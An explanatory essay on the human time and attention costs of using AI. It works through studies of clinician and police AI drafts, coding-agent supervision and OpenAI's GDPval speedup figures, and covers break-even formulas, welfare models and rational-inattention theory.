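# The cost of human time and attention in working with AI, and how much of the benefit it takes away

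## Human time and attention as a cost of using AI

A person using an AI system has to decide whether it suits the task, explain the task, wait, read the output, and find and fix any mistakes. Interaction cost is the time, attention and effort a person spends to get usable work out of the system. Any estimate of what AI assistance is worth should include it, because it can cancel out the benefit even when the system finishes its part in seconds.

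For example, many hospitals let patients write to their doctors online, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital who answered 919 such messages between March and June 2024. For each message, the clinician could start from a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4 or from a blank page, and the record system logged the times.

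| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| AI draft, mostly discarded | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| AI draft, at least a tenth of the wording kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

The rows do not add up because each figure is a separate median. Clinicians who kept a fair part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing and 19 seconds more reading than those who started from a blank page. The two groups' total times differed by four seconds, which is well within chance. This was not an experiment. Clinicians chose whether to use the draft for each message, and they may have kept the drafts that answered easy questions. They also sent longer replies when they kept the draft (54 words against 34), so they may have used some of the saved effort to say more. A newer model's drafts would presumably need less rewriting,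 but clinicians would still have to read them.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that 122 physicians in San Diego spent more time reading when they had AI drafts, while their time replying did not change and their replies got longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of such drafts and found that clinicians edited nearly everything before sending it and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

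When an AI tool saves no time, reading and checking its output may not be the reason. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, half of whom used Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report. The manufacturer had publicised one officer's estimate that it cut time spent on reports by 82%, but the trial found no significant saving over 755 reports. Its main estimate is imprecise because a few reports stayed open for very long, but among reports finished within an hour, the two groups differed by less than a minute. Adams and colleagues suspect that the narrative was never the slow part, because officers already had templates and still had to enter every witness and piece of property by hand. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the same product and dropped it, and their deputy chief did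 blame reading time, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Adams, quoted by the civil-liberties group ACLU, also points to a 2025 study of a different tool that added 18.5 minutes per incident.

### The stages at which a person pays

Programmers have handed over more of their work to AI than most people. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers who gave their own tasks to coding agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps from one instruction. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The diagrams showed seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the notes that guide the agent next time. If we add an initial decision and a return to interrupted work, the list also fits much work outside programming.

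Deciding whether to use an AI tool takes time and attention, even when the answer is no. The Dutch clinicians saw the patient's message and the AI draft together and had to choose whether to start from the draft. Ear, nose and throat doctors did so 93% of the time, and oncologists 21%. Of the 529 replies that began from a draft, 302 kept less than a tenth of its wording. Some of those were probably accidental clicks, but a clinician who misjudges a draft spends time reading it and still has to write the reply.

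Explaining the task comes next. One developer studied by Park and colleagues usually writes down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for, while others revise the plan with an AI several times before any work starts. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on a program they had never seen. They grouped the developers by how well they performed and how well they understood the result, and the groups spent on average between 11% and 18% of their time writing instructions. A long explanation may save time overall, since developers on Reddit reported that careful plans spared them rounds of correction later, but nobody timed this.

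Waiting for AI used to take up little of a programmer's time. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers label recordings of their own sessions with an early Copilot, which proposed code as they typed, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2% of the time. An agent can run far longer, and developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mention runs of 15 to 25 minutes for bigger jobs. Some people watch the agent work, and in Qiao and colleagues' recordings the groups spent an average of between 11% and 38% of the session watching. Others do something else in the meantime. One of Park and colleagues' participants plans the next piece of work, and another puts on YouTube.

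Then the person reads the result and checks it. Checking here means the user's own effort to find errors, while review means checking by a second person before the work is accepted, as when a colleague approves a change to a program. A developer in Park and colleagues' study explained that even a good plan doesn't remove the need for checking, because the agent fills gaps in the plan with guesses that show only in the finished work. Another developer runs the tests first, then tries the feature by hand. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, programmers spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. All the activities that existed only because of the tool took up 51.5% of the session. Some programmers accepted suggestions and planned to look at them later. They edited 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked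 before accepting.

People do much of the work of checking AI output without noticing it. In a survey of engineers, more said they spent less time testing than said they spent more, and *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that they don't count scanning an AI's output for errors as testing. People also seem to spend more time and attention when the stakes are higher. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers about 250,000 conversations, people engaged more actively with the output of high-stakes tasks, and those conversations were nearly twice as long as the ones about passing matters. Important tasks may also be bigger, so the extra length is only a rough sign of extra care.

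People can correct an AI's output by telling the AI what is wrong or by fixing it themselves. Developers often make small changes by hand because it is quicker. Even a good correction tool saves less time than it appears to. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) compared searching and editing an AI's record of a meal by hand with stating the correction and letting the system rebuild the record. Stating the correction took 51.1% fewer clicks but only 21.0% less time. People still had to work out what to say, wait, and inspect the new version.

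Finally, people have to return to whatever they were doing before, or to an agent they left running an hour ago. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Some 37% often restarted sessions that had grown too long or confused, and 25% lost progress when the agent's working context reset without warning. Even so, the developers were mostly pleased with their agents, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

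### Time, attention and interpretation

Minutes spent on one task can't be spent on another, and an employer can add them up and put a price on them. A faster model or a shorter draft saves time directly.

Bounded attention means that a person can take in and weigh only so much information in a given time. A developer running four agents has the same eight hours as a developer running one, but has four streams of output to follow. Speeding up the agents makes this worse. Having less to watch helps, as does choosing better what to look at.

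Interpretation is the effort to work out what the output means and whether it is right, and it varies enormously with the reader. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), an account of a mathematical result reached with AI help, the human effort moved from producing arguments to verifying them, which required its own expertise. One of Qiao and colleagues' developers delivered code that passed 112 of 136 tests, but had hardly opened the files and scored zero when asked to explain it. Presentation also matters, and some early Copilot users accepted suggestions just so that the editor would show them in colour instead of grey. Fluent prose can hinder interpretation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation makes a doctor less likely to form a different interpretation. More time is little use to someone who cannot judge the output, but training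 might help, as might a layout that makes the doubtful parts easy to see.

Measuring time captures the first of these limits but only part of the other two. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a pilot of AI drafts during which clinicians' scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved, while their reading, writing and reply times did not change. Researchers who want a single number have to use a proxy. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) counts the text a user writes and the text the AI returns, and acknowledges that this leaves out attention and the effort of judging whether an answer is correct.

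### Herbert Simon and scarce attention

The idea that information consumes its readers' attention is older than AI tools. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from the essay.

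The recipient of information therefore bears most of its cost. Simon told his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells his story about a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without asking whether officials could read the extra messages. Simon's rule was that a new system relieves an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. By that rule, an AI system that reduces ten reports to a page may help, but one that expands a line of instructions into ten pages for somebody to check may not.

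Karl Deutsch, who spoke at the same session, thought the word "attention" covered too much. He broke it into steps: noticing something, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out, and learning from what happens. Supervising an AI agent involves nearly all of them.

Simon's remark was part of a larger project. Economic theory had long assumed a person who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can compute the best choice. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing that person with one who has the information and computing power of real organisms, and he soon named the idea bounded rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. Unlike a perfectly rational user, a real user of an AI system doesn't know which sentence of a draft is wrong before reading it, so they have to choose where to look and will sometimes choose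 badly.

### Opportunity cost, net gain and welfare

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same time or attention. A twenty-minute wait has a low opportunity cost for a developer who can plan the next task meanwhile, but a developer who has to sit and approve each step loses twenty minutes of other work.

Gross gain is the benefit of AI assistance before subtracting interaction costs and the effects of missed errors, and net gain is what remains afterwards. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With an AI draft, its author spends five minutes on instructions, fifteen on reading and checking, and ten on corrections. The gross gain is an hour and the interaction cost is thirty minutes, which leaves a net gain of thirty minutes. If someone later loses forty minutes because of a missed error, the net gain becomes minus ten minutes.

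Errors get through partly because people check a machine less carefully once they rely on it. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

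Welfare is the total benefit minus the total cost for everyone affected, not just the user. Adams and colleagues point out that sergeants could send back fewer police reports if the reports were better, and that lawyers could take longer to read them if they were more detailed. Measuring only the time an officer spends writing would miss both effects. Similarly, a patient who receives a longer reply has more to read, but may also feel better looked after.

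Estimating the total effect starts with a single task and the point at which the tool is no longer worth using. Models of attention and checking come next, followed by measurements of the time people spend and the errors they miss. The gain then has to pass through review queues before it reaches a firm's output, which raises the question of what people should check at all. The last question is how much welfare the saved time produces.

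## The net gain on a single task

An AI draft saves time on average if asking, reading and checking, plus the chance of a bad draft times the cost of redoing it, take less time than working by hand. In symbols:

A + V + q × R < H

Here A is the time spent asking, V the time spent reading and checking, q the chance of a bad draft, R the time to redo a bad draft, and H the time to do the whole job by hand.

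Suppose the 60-minute report still takes 5 minutes of asking and 15 of checking, but now four in five drafts need no corrections and the other is so bad that the author starts again by hand. The expected time is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes, a net gain of 28. This is an average over four reports that take 20 minutes each and one that takes 80, which is 20 more than writing it by hand from the start.

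When a bad draft means starting from scratch, R equals H, and AI saves time as long as q stays below 1 − (A + V) / H. If asking and checking take 20 minutes and the job takes 60 by hand, AI breaks even when two drafts in three are bad. If one draft in five is bad, checking can take up to 43 minutes before the gain disappears. These margins are wide because the job is long. On a 25-minute job with the same 20 minutes of asking and checking, one bad draft in five removes the gain, and on a job of less than 20 minutes even an AI that never produces a bad draft loses time. This is why the Dutch clinicians, whose replies to patients took about two and a half minutes with or without a draft, were close to break-even.

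| Change to the 60-minute example | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 min | 28 min |
| Every draft is good | 20 min | 40 min |
| Half the drafts are bad | 50 min | 10 min |
| Checking takes 30 minutes | 47 min | 13 min |
| A bad draft needs 15 minutes of repair instead of a fresh start | 23 min | 37 min |
| The author can recognise a bad draft in 2 minutes | 29 min | 31 min |

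With a model that never failed, the job would still take 20 minutes, which is three times as fast as working by hand, and better drafts could not shorten it further. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the part of a job that stays slow limits the speed of the whole.

The author could also respond to a bad draft by asking again. If each attempt takes 20 minutes and has the same four-in-five chance of success, a good draft takes 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes on average. Retrying until a draft is good beats working by hand under the same condition as a single try does, but the average gain or loss is larger. But real attempts are not independent. A task that a model has failed once will probably be hard for it the second time too, although the user may by then have learned how to ask.

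The sum also assumes that the author recognises every bad draft, so it leaves out missed errors, which need a separate estimate. It takes checking time as given, whereas the worker in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) chooses how hard to check.

### What checking does to OpenAI's estimates

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, makes almost the same calculation for office work. The researchers asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn pieces of their own work into tasks for AI models. Other experts then compared each model's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which. For 220 tasks, the researchers estimated how long an expert would take to try the model, check its draft for their own use (which the paper calls "review"), and do the task by hand if the draft was not good enough.

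Professionals reported that a task took them 404 minutes by hand on average, and other experts reviewed these reports. Checking took 109 minutes, the average time graders spent when they first graded a task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the professional's 39.0% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert redoes the other 61% in full. The expected time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 44 minutes less than doing the task by hand.

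| Model | Draft preferred | Speedup, model's time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A figure below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but the only one that made the expert slower. An expert who kept asking it for drafts would take more than twice as long as one working by hand. With these averages, an expert must be able to use between 27% and 28% of the drafts to break even, and o4-mini's drafts barely reach that rate. The models' speed hardly matters, because even GPT-5's 4.5 minutes are a small part of a six-hour process.

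OpenAI's public claims are much larger. According to Lijo, its announcement of GDPval described the best models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) puts the model at more than 11 times the speed of experts and less than 1% of the cost. These figures count only the model's work. The GPT-5.2 announcement mentions human oversight but includes no time for it.

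A speedup of 1.12 is probably too low for GPT-5, because it assumes that every failed draft is redone from scratch. An expert who finds one broken chart will fix the chart and keep the rest. Lijo varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from nothing to a full redo, and gets speedups from 3.56 down to 1.12. The actual speedup depends on how bad the failures were. When a second group of experts rated GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the professional's version, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If only the bad and catastrophic drafts, about 18% of all drafts, needed redoing, the average task would take about 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast as doing it by hand. The 109 minutes of checking may also be more than someone would need on their own task, because the graders had to learn an unfamiliar task first and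 compare at least two versions of the work.

Other omissions make the AI look better than it is. The GDPval calculation doesn't count the time it takes to write a prompt, because every prompt already contained the full context. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, and GPT-5 did worse. The published speedups can also be reproduced from the overall averages alone, which treats failures as equally likely on short and long tasks. But models won less often on long tasks, so the failed tasks would take longer than average to redo. Finally, Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of the failures they had rated. They also left out the time it takes to review a human professional's work, and counting that time would make the AI look better.

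Newer models produce usable drafts far more often. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, released that April. The next table repeats the one-try calculation with these scores. It keeps the 404- and 109-minute figures but leaves out the model's running time, on the assumption that the expert does something else meanwhile.

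| Drafts the expert can use | Share | Expert's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, clear wins only | 49.8% | 312 min | 1.3× |
| GPT-5.2, wins or ties | 70.9% | 227 min | 1.8× |
| GPT-5.5, wins or ties | 84.9% | 170 min | 2.4× |
| A perfect model | 100% | 109 min | 3.7× |

The two rows for GPT-5.2 differ only in whether the expert redoes a draft that is as good as their own. Few people would redo one, so "wins or ties" seems the better standard. By that standard, better drafts have already produced most of the gain they can, and checking now takes the largest share of the time. Halving the checking time would cut a GPT-5.5 user's total to about 115 minutes, almost as good as having a model that never failed.

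### A welfare function with the cost inside it

Minutes are not all that a person gives up. A dense answer is tiring to read, and more so for a beginner. Lalmohammed (2025), in *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents*, tries to include such costs in a welfare function, a formula that adds up benefits and costs for a whole group of people. It starts from utility, the benefit that one person gets from one AI output:

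utility = trust × signal strength − risk aversion × perceived risk − C

Signal strength stands for the reliability of the output, and C for what the interaction costs the person:

C = AI complexity / human expertise + 1 / available time

Total welfare is then:

W = utility summed over approved outputs + φ × collaboration index − ψ × resources consumed − α × variance of utility

The collaboration index is meant to capture what people and AI achieve together beyond what each would achieve alone. The variance term lowers welfare when some people benefit much more than others. "Resources consumed" is the sum of C over all people, and the Greek letters are weights. A person's approval of an output is partly random, but is more likely when trust and signal strength are high, and less likely when risk and C are high.

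The components of C are sensible. Experts can judge a complicated answer more easily than non-experts can, and an interruption is more disruptive to someone in a hurry. The problem is how Lalmohammed combines these components.

The two parts of C have no common unit. Complexity divided by expertise is a ratio of two scores, while 1 / available time is measured per minute or per hour, and the paper doesn't specify which. A person with 10 minutes to spare has a time cost of 0.1 if the modeller counts in minutes and 6 if the modeller counts in hours. C also leaves out the time the person actually spends. The person with 10 minutes has the same time cost whether the output takes one minute to check or nine. A better version would multiply the minutes spent by the value of a minute, and let that value rise when time is short.

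Lalmohammed also subtracts C twice, once inside utility and again as the efficiency penalty. C therefore has a weight of 1 + ψ for each approved output, although the person incurs it only once. The weight φ similarly appears twice, once in the definition of the collaboration index and again in front of the index.

The utility sum leaves out rejected outputs, even though someone had to read them. The efficiency penalty still counts the reader's effort, but only with weight ψ, so the model gives reading a useless draft less weight than reading a good one. In the 60-minute example, leaving out the rejected drafts would raise the apparent saving from 28 minutes to 32, because it would ignore the 20 minutes wasted on every fifth draft. Counting C once for every output that someone reads, approved or not, and dropping the efficiency penalty would fix both faults.

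Lalmohammed's starting values for the formula determine much of the outcome. Available time starts between 5 and 20, so the time term lies between 0.05 and 0.2. Complexity starts between 0.8 and 1.5 and expertise between 1 and 2, so their ratio, the complexity term, lies between 0.4 and 1.5. Even the smallest complexity term is twice the largest time term. Giving the busiest person four times as much time lowers C by 0.15, whereas doubling a beginner's expertise can lower it by 0.75. Training therefore appears to matter more than free time because of the ranges chosen. If the 5 to 20 were minutes and the modeller converted them to hours, the time term would run from 3 to 12 and outweigh everything else.

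The starting ranges also give the average output negative utility, even before the model subtracts anything for risk, because trust times signal strength averages 0.75 and C averages about 0.89.

Lalmohammed then simulates 100 people and 500 AI agents over 150 rounds, pairing them at random each round. When a person approves an output, that person's trust and the AI agent's signal strength both go up. Welfare climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Higher AI complexity or perceived risk lowers it, and greater human expertise raises it. Complexity and risk lower welfare because the formula has a minus sign in front of them, and the simulation uses no data from real people. The results therefore can't be the "robust support for the proposed theoretical framework" that Lalmohammed takes them to be.

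This economy also has no wrong answers. Approval raises trust and reliability whatever the person has approved, and trust multiplies the benefit, so people who stopped reading and approved everything would appear to be doing very well, though in a real office their behavior would be automation complacency.

A simulation like this can show what a set of assumptions implies when many people and systems interact, such as how quickly approvals settle down or whether some people fall behind. It could help compare policies if measured reading times and error rates replaced the invented ranges. For now, it doesn't estimate how much time and attention people spend working with AI, or how much of the benefit this takes away.

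### A minimum gain per unit of cost

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, avoid adding unlike things together by dividing one by the other. They are interested in predictions, such as a dermatologist using AI to judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. Their gross gain is the error of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is smaller, minus the error of the two together. The collaboration is worthwhile if

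gross gain / interaction cost > λ

where λ (lambda) is the least improvement in accuracy that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. The cost can be in minutes, staff-hours or money, and includes second opinions, documentation and lost throughput as well as the user's own effort.

Suppose an examiner working alone gets 10% of cases wrong, a tool alone gets 8% wrong, and the two together get 5% wrong. The gross gain over the tool alone is 3 percentage points. If working together adds 6 minutes to each case, the gain is half a point per added minute. That is enough for a laboratory that requires 0.3 points per minute, but not for one that requires a full point.

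Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic examiner for whom such gains aren't worth the time they take. She compares voices on recordings with the help of a speaker-recognition tool, and the two nearly always agree. Combining their judgments improves accuracy slightly, but every extra round takes up scarce time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. As a result, the queue of investigations and hearings gets longer.

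An institution can set λ in three ways, according to Ferrario and colleagues: from an existing policy, by analogy with thresholds in fields like health economics, or by consulting experts and the people affected. Whichever it uses, it should publish the number and the reasons for it. Anyone who disagrees then has one number to argue about, which is an advantage over a welfare function with several hidden weights.

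λ is in effect the value of a minute divided by the value of avoiding an error. It rises when staff are scarce and falls when the stakes are high, since it is worth spending more time to prevent a death than a typing mistake. They suggest a high λ for hospitals and other high-risk institutions, where they expect interaction to be burdensome, but a busy hospital has both scarce staff and high stakes, so its λ could be high or low.

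An average can also hide minutes of checking that add little. The first two minutes may catch most of the errors and the next four almost none, yet the average over all six can still pass the test. One of their own examples, a rule for whether to add one more minute of expert review, handles this better because it depends only on what the extra minute achieves.

Unlike the break-even formula, the threshold requires an improvement in accuracy. In the 60-minute example, the author produces an equally good report in roughly half the time, which is a clear gain but would not meet this requirement. The threshold also compares the human and AI together with whichever does better alone, whereas the formula compares AI assistance only with working by hand. So the formula suits work that a person hands over to save time, and the threshold suits decisions where a person spends extra time considering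 AI advice in the hope of being right more often.

### Minutes, money or utility

Human effort is easiest to measure in minutes, but this counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of close reading. It also makes people look more efficient when they skip checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other, who is careless, likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, which counts as a larger time saving even though both wrong figures are still in the brief.

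Lijo's remedy is to report the break-even point, which is the correction time per error at which the tool stops saving time overall. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time only if each error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to correct. The 28 minutes saved in the report-writing example would disappear if one report in twenty contained an extra missed error and each such error took 560 minutes to correct. Readers can then judge whether an error in their own work would take that long.

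Measuring in money lets a researcher add up the AI's fee, the wages of everyone involved and the cost of mistakes. It also shows how the fee compares with the cost of human time. In GDPval, a GPT-5 draft cost less than a dollar and checking it cost $86. But the result depends on whose wages the researcher uses. With the same drafts and the same experts, GPT-5's one-try speedup of 1.12 becomes a cost improvement of 1.18, because checking costs 79 cents a minute and working by hand costs 89. Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages, and they note that experts as experienced as theirs would probably cost more. Wages are also only a rough guide to opportunity cost. Half an hour saved at the end of the day may be worth nothing to the employer, while half an hour of a surgeon's time may be worth much more than the surgeon's pay. Lijo keeps minutes and money in separate columns because the value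 of a minute varies between workplaces.

Utility can include things that time and money leave out, such as fatigue, worry or the satisfaction of doing a job well, and some such measure is hard to avoid when assessing the welfare of a whole society. But nobody can measure utility directly, so the modeller has to choose the scale and the weights. Mistakes like counting the same loss twice are hard to notice because the resulting number has no everyday meaning. If Lalmohammed had stated how many minutes one unit of C was worth, the problem with the time term would have been obvious.

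## Attention costs when AI advises and a person decides

In the break-even formula, checking time is fixed, but people decide how closely to look at each case, and advice changes that decision. Economists model such choices with the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced and Mackowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt review in *Rational Inattention*. The theory assumes that people with limited attention choose what to attend to, weighing better decisions against the attention they require. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay later worked out what it implies for choices among a few options.

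### A price for attention

In the simplest version, a person maximises

expected payoff − λ × information gathered

Information here means reduced uncertainty. If b is the probability a person assigns to one of two answers, the usual measure of uncertainty is −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b). It is 0.69 when b is 0.5, 0.33 when b is 0.9, and zero when the person is certain. The information someone gathers is the average drop in this measure between starting to look and deciding.

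λ is the price of one unit of information. It rises with time pressure, because attention to one case then takes more away from others. (It is unrelated to the λ in Ferrario and colleagues' threshold.)

Suppose a clerk has to approve or reject an invoice, and gets a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Matějka and McKay's results imply that she investigates until the odds in favour of one answer reach e^(1/λ) to 1. If the odds are already that good, she doesn't investigate at all. At λ = 1 the required odds are 2.72 to 1, or a probability of about 0.73. A clerk who starts at 0.5 therefore investigates until she is 73% sure, and is right 73% of the time. Her expected payoff rises by 0.23, but the attention she uses offsets 0.11 of that gain.

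| λ | Belief at which she stops looking | Uncertainty removed, starting from 0.5 | Payoff minus attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 87% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 47% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 16% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 4% | 0.56 |

Doubling the payoff changes a clerk's behaviour in the same way as halving λ, so a rushed clerk may check an important invoice as carefully as a relaxed clerk checks a trivial one.

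Now suppose that λ is 1 and an AI tool gives her advice. If the advice moves her belief from 0.5 to 0.9, she is past 0.73 and stops investigating. She saves attention and is right more often. But a warning about an invoice that looked routine may move her belief from 0.9 to 0.5, so she starts an investigation she would otherwise have skipped. Good advice can therefore reduce or increase the attention she uses. It can also make a sensible person check less, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether automation complacency is a bias.

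### More work for people short of time

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2023), in *Human and Machine*, apply this theory to a person who decides with the help of a machine. In their model, the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and the person takes it in without effort. They prove that such a machine always improves overall accuracy but can make one type of error, such as false positives, more common. It can also make people work harder when they are already short of attention because of time pressure or multitasking.

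Boyacı and colleagues build on the same formula by Matějka and McKay, so the clerk can illustrate all three results. Suppose one invoice in ten is faulty, and a tool flags one invoice in five, including every faulty one. The clerk can approve the unflagged invoices without checking them, but each flagged invoice is equally likely to be faulty or sound.

| Per 1,000 invoices | Faulty ones approved | Sound ones rejected | Information gathered |
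|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with time (λ = 0.25), no tool | 16 | 2 | 235 |
| Clerk with time, with tool | 2 | 2 | 121 |
| Busy clerk (λ = 1), no tool | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Busy clerk, with tool | 27 | 27 | 22 |

Without the tool, the busy clerk approves everything unread, because a belief of 0.9 is already above her stopping point of 0.73. The tool cuts her mistakes from 100 to 54, but she now rejects 27 sound invoices, up from none, and has to investigate 200 flagged invoices. The clerk with more time used to look at every invoice, and the tool halves her effort. In this example, the tool saves effort if λ is below about 0.37 and adds effort above that.

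The busy clerk still gains from the tool, since her own payoff after attention costs rises from 0.90 to 0.92 per invoice. But a manager who bought it to relieve overworked staff might be surprised. If a rejected invoice loses the firm a supplier, the new errors may matter more than the old ones, and the accuracy result counts both types equally.

Two assumptions favour the AI: that it is never wrong about the cases it settles, and that its advice takes no attention to read. The second is false for at least some tools, since reading the AI drafts took the Dutch clinicians extra time.

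### How accurate advice can worsen decisions

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, test how far the reassuring result about accuracy extends. They still assume that advice takes no attention to read, and they judge a decision by its payoff before subtracting the cost of attention. They prove that if the world can be in only two states, such as a sound invoice or a faulty one, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, for any payoffs and a wide family of attention costs. With three states, advice can lower the average quality of decisions.

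In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. 30% of patients have a mild condition that treatment helps a little (a payoff of 1), 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful (−3), and 10% have a severe condition that treatment helps a lot (3). Not treating has a payoff of 0. An AI tool identifies every severe case perfectly but can't tell the other two conditions apart.

| | Payoff from decisions | Attention cost | Net |
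|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| Doctor with AI | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Without the tool, the doctor investigates because she might find a severe case, and she also finds some of the mild ones. Once the tool has picked out the severe cases, finding the mild ones isn't worth the effort, so she stops looking and treats nobody else. Counting the effort she saves, the doctor is much better off, but the quality of decisions falls by 17.6%, and the patients with the mild condition are worse off. Whether the tool is a success depends on whether the doctor's effort counts, and an outside observer often can't see that effort.

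Advice can also draw attention to the wrong place. In another of their examples, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. Advice that makes the routine category more likely leads the person to give more attention to recognising it and less to distinctions that matter more. Quality drops slightly, by about 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. If advice is hard to understand, the person may ignore it and investigate as before. If it is easy to understand but incomplete, the person may stop an investigation that would have found something. Similarly, a more informative tool can lead to worse decisions than a less informative one until it is good enough to replace the investigation it discourages. These proofs use payoffs that the researchers chose, and they show that harm is possible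 but not how often it occurs. They still give a hospital or a bank a reason to track follow-up tests and searches of records as well as final decisions, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

### Counting the same evidence twice

All of these models assume that people combine advice correctly with what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. They show that

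realised benefit = value of the AI's new information − penalty for combining it badly

The value of the new information is what a perfect reasoner with the person's knowledge would gain by also seeing the AI's advice. The penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are from that reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the value of the information, the person would do better without AI. The equation is exact when researchers score decisions by squared error or certain related measures.

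An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much new information it gives the person it advises. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent and both results are positive, the chance is 83%, so an AI that would be nearly useless alone can be decisive for the doctor. But an AI that reads the same X-ray in the same way as an expert may add almost nothing, however accurate it is.

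Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. People often treat advice as independent confirmation even when it rests on the same facts, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Take an estate agent who values a house from six recent sales nearby, together with general knowledge that is worth as much to her as the six sales. An AI gives her a single figure based on its own set of sales, and she combines the two as if they had no sales in common. Their formulas give the following changes, as percentages of her average squared error without AI:

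| The AI's evidence | Value of new information | Penalty | Realised benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sales, all new to her | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 3 sales, 1 already known | 10.5% | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| 3 sales, 2 already known | 3.4% | 4.8% | −1.3% |
| 6 sales, 4 already known | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

(The third row is off by a tenth because of rounding.) When she knows two of the three sales, the AI makes her valuations slightly worse, because she gives too much weight to the sales she counts twice. A perfect reasoner would still have gained a little from the same advice.

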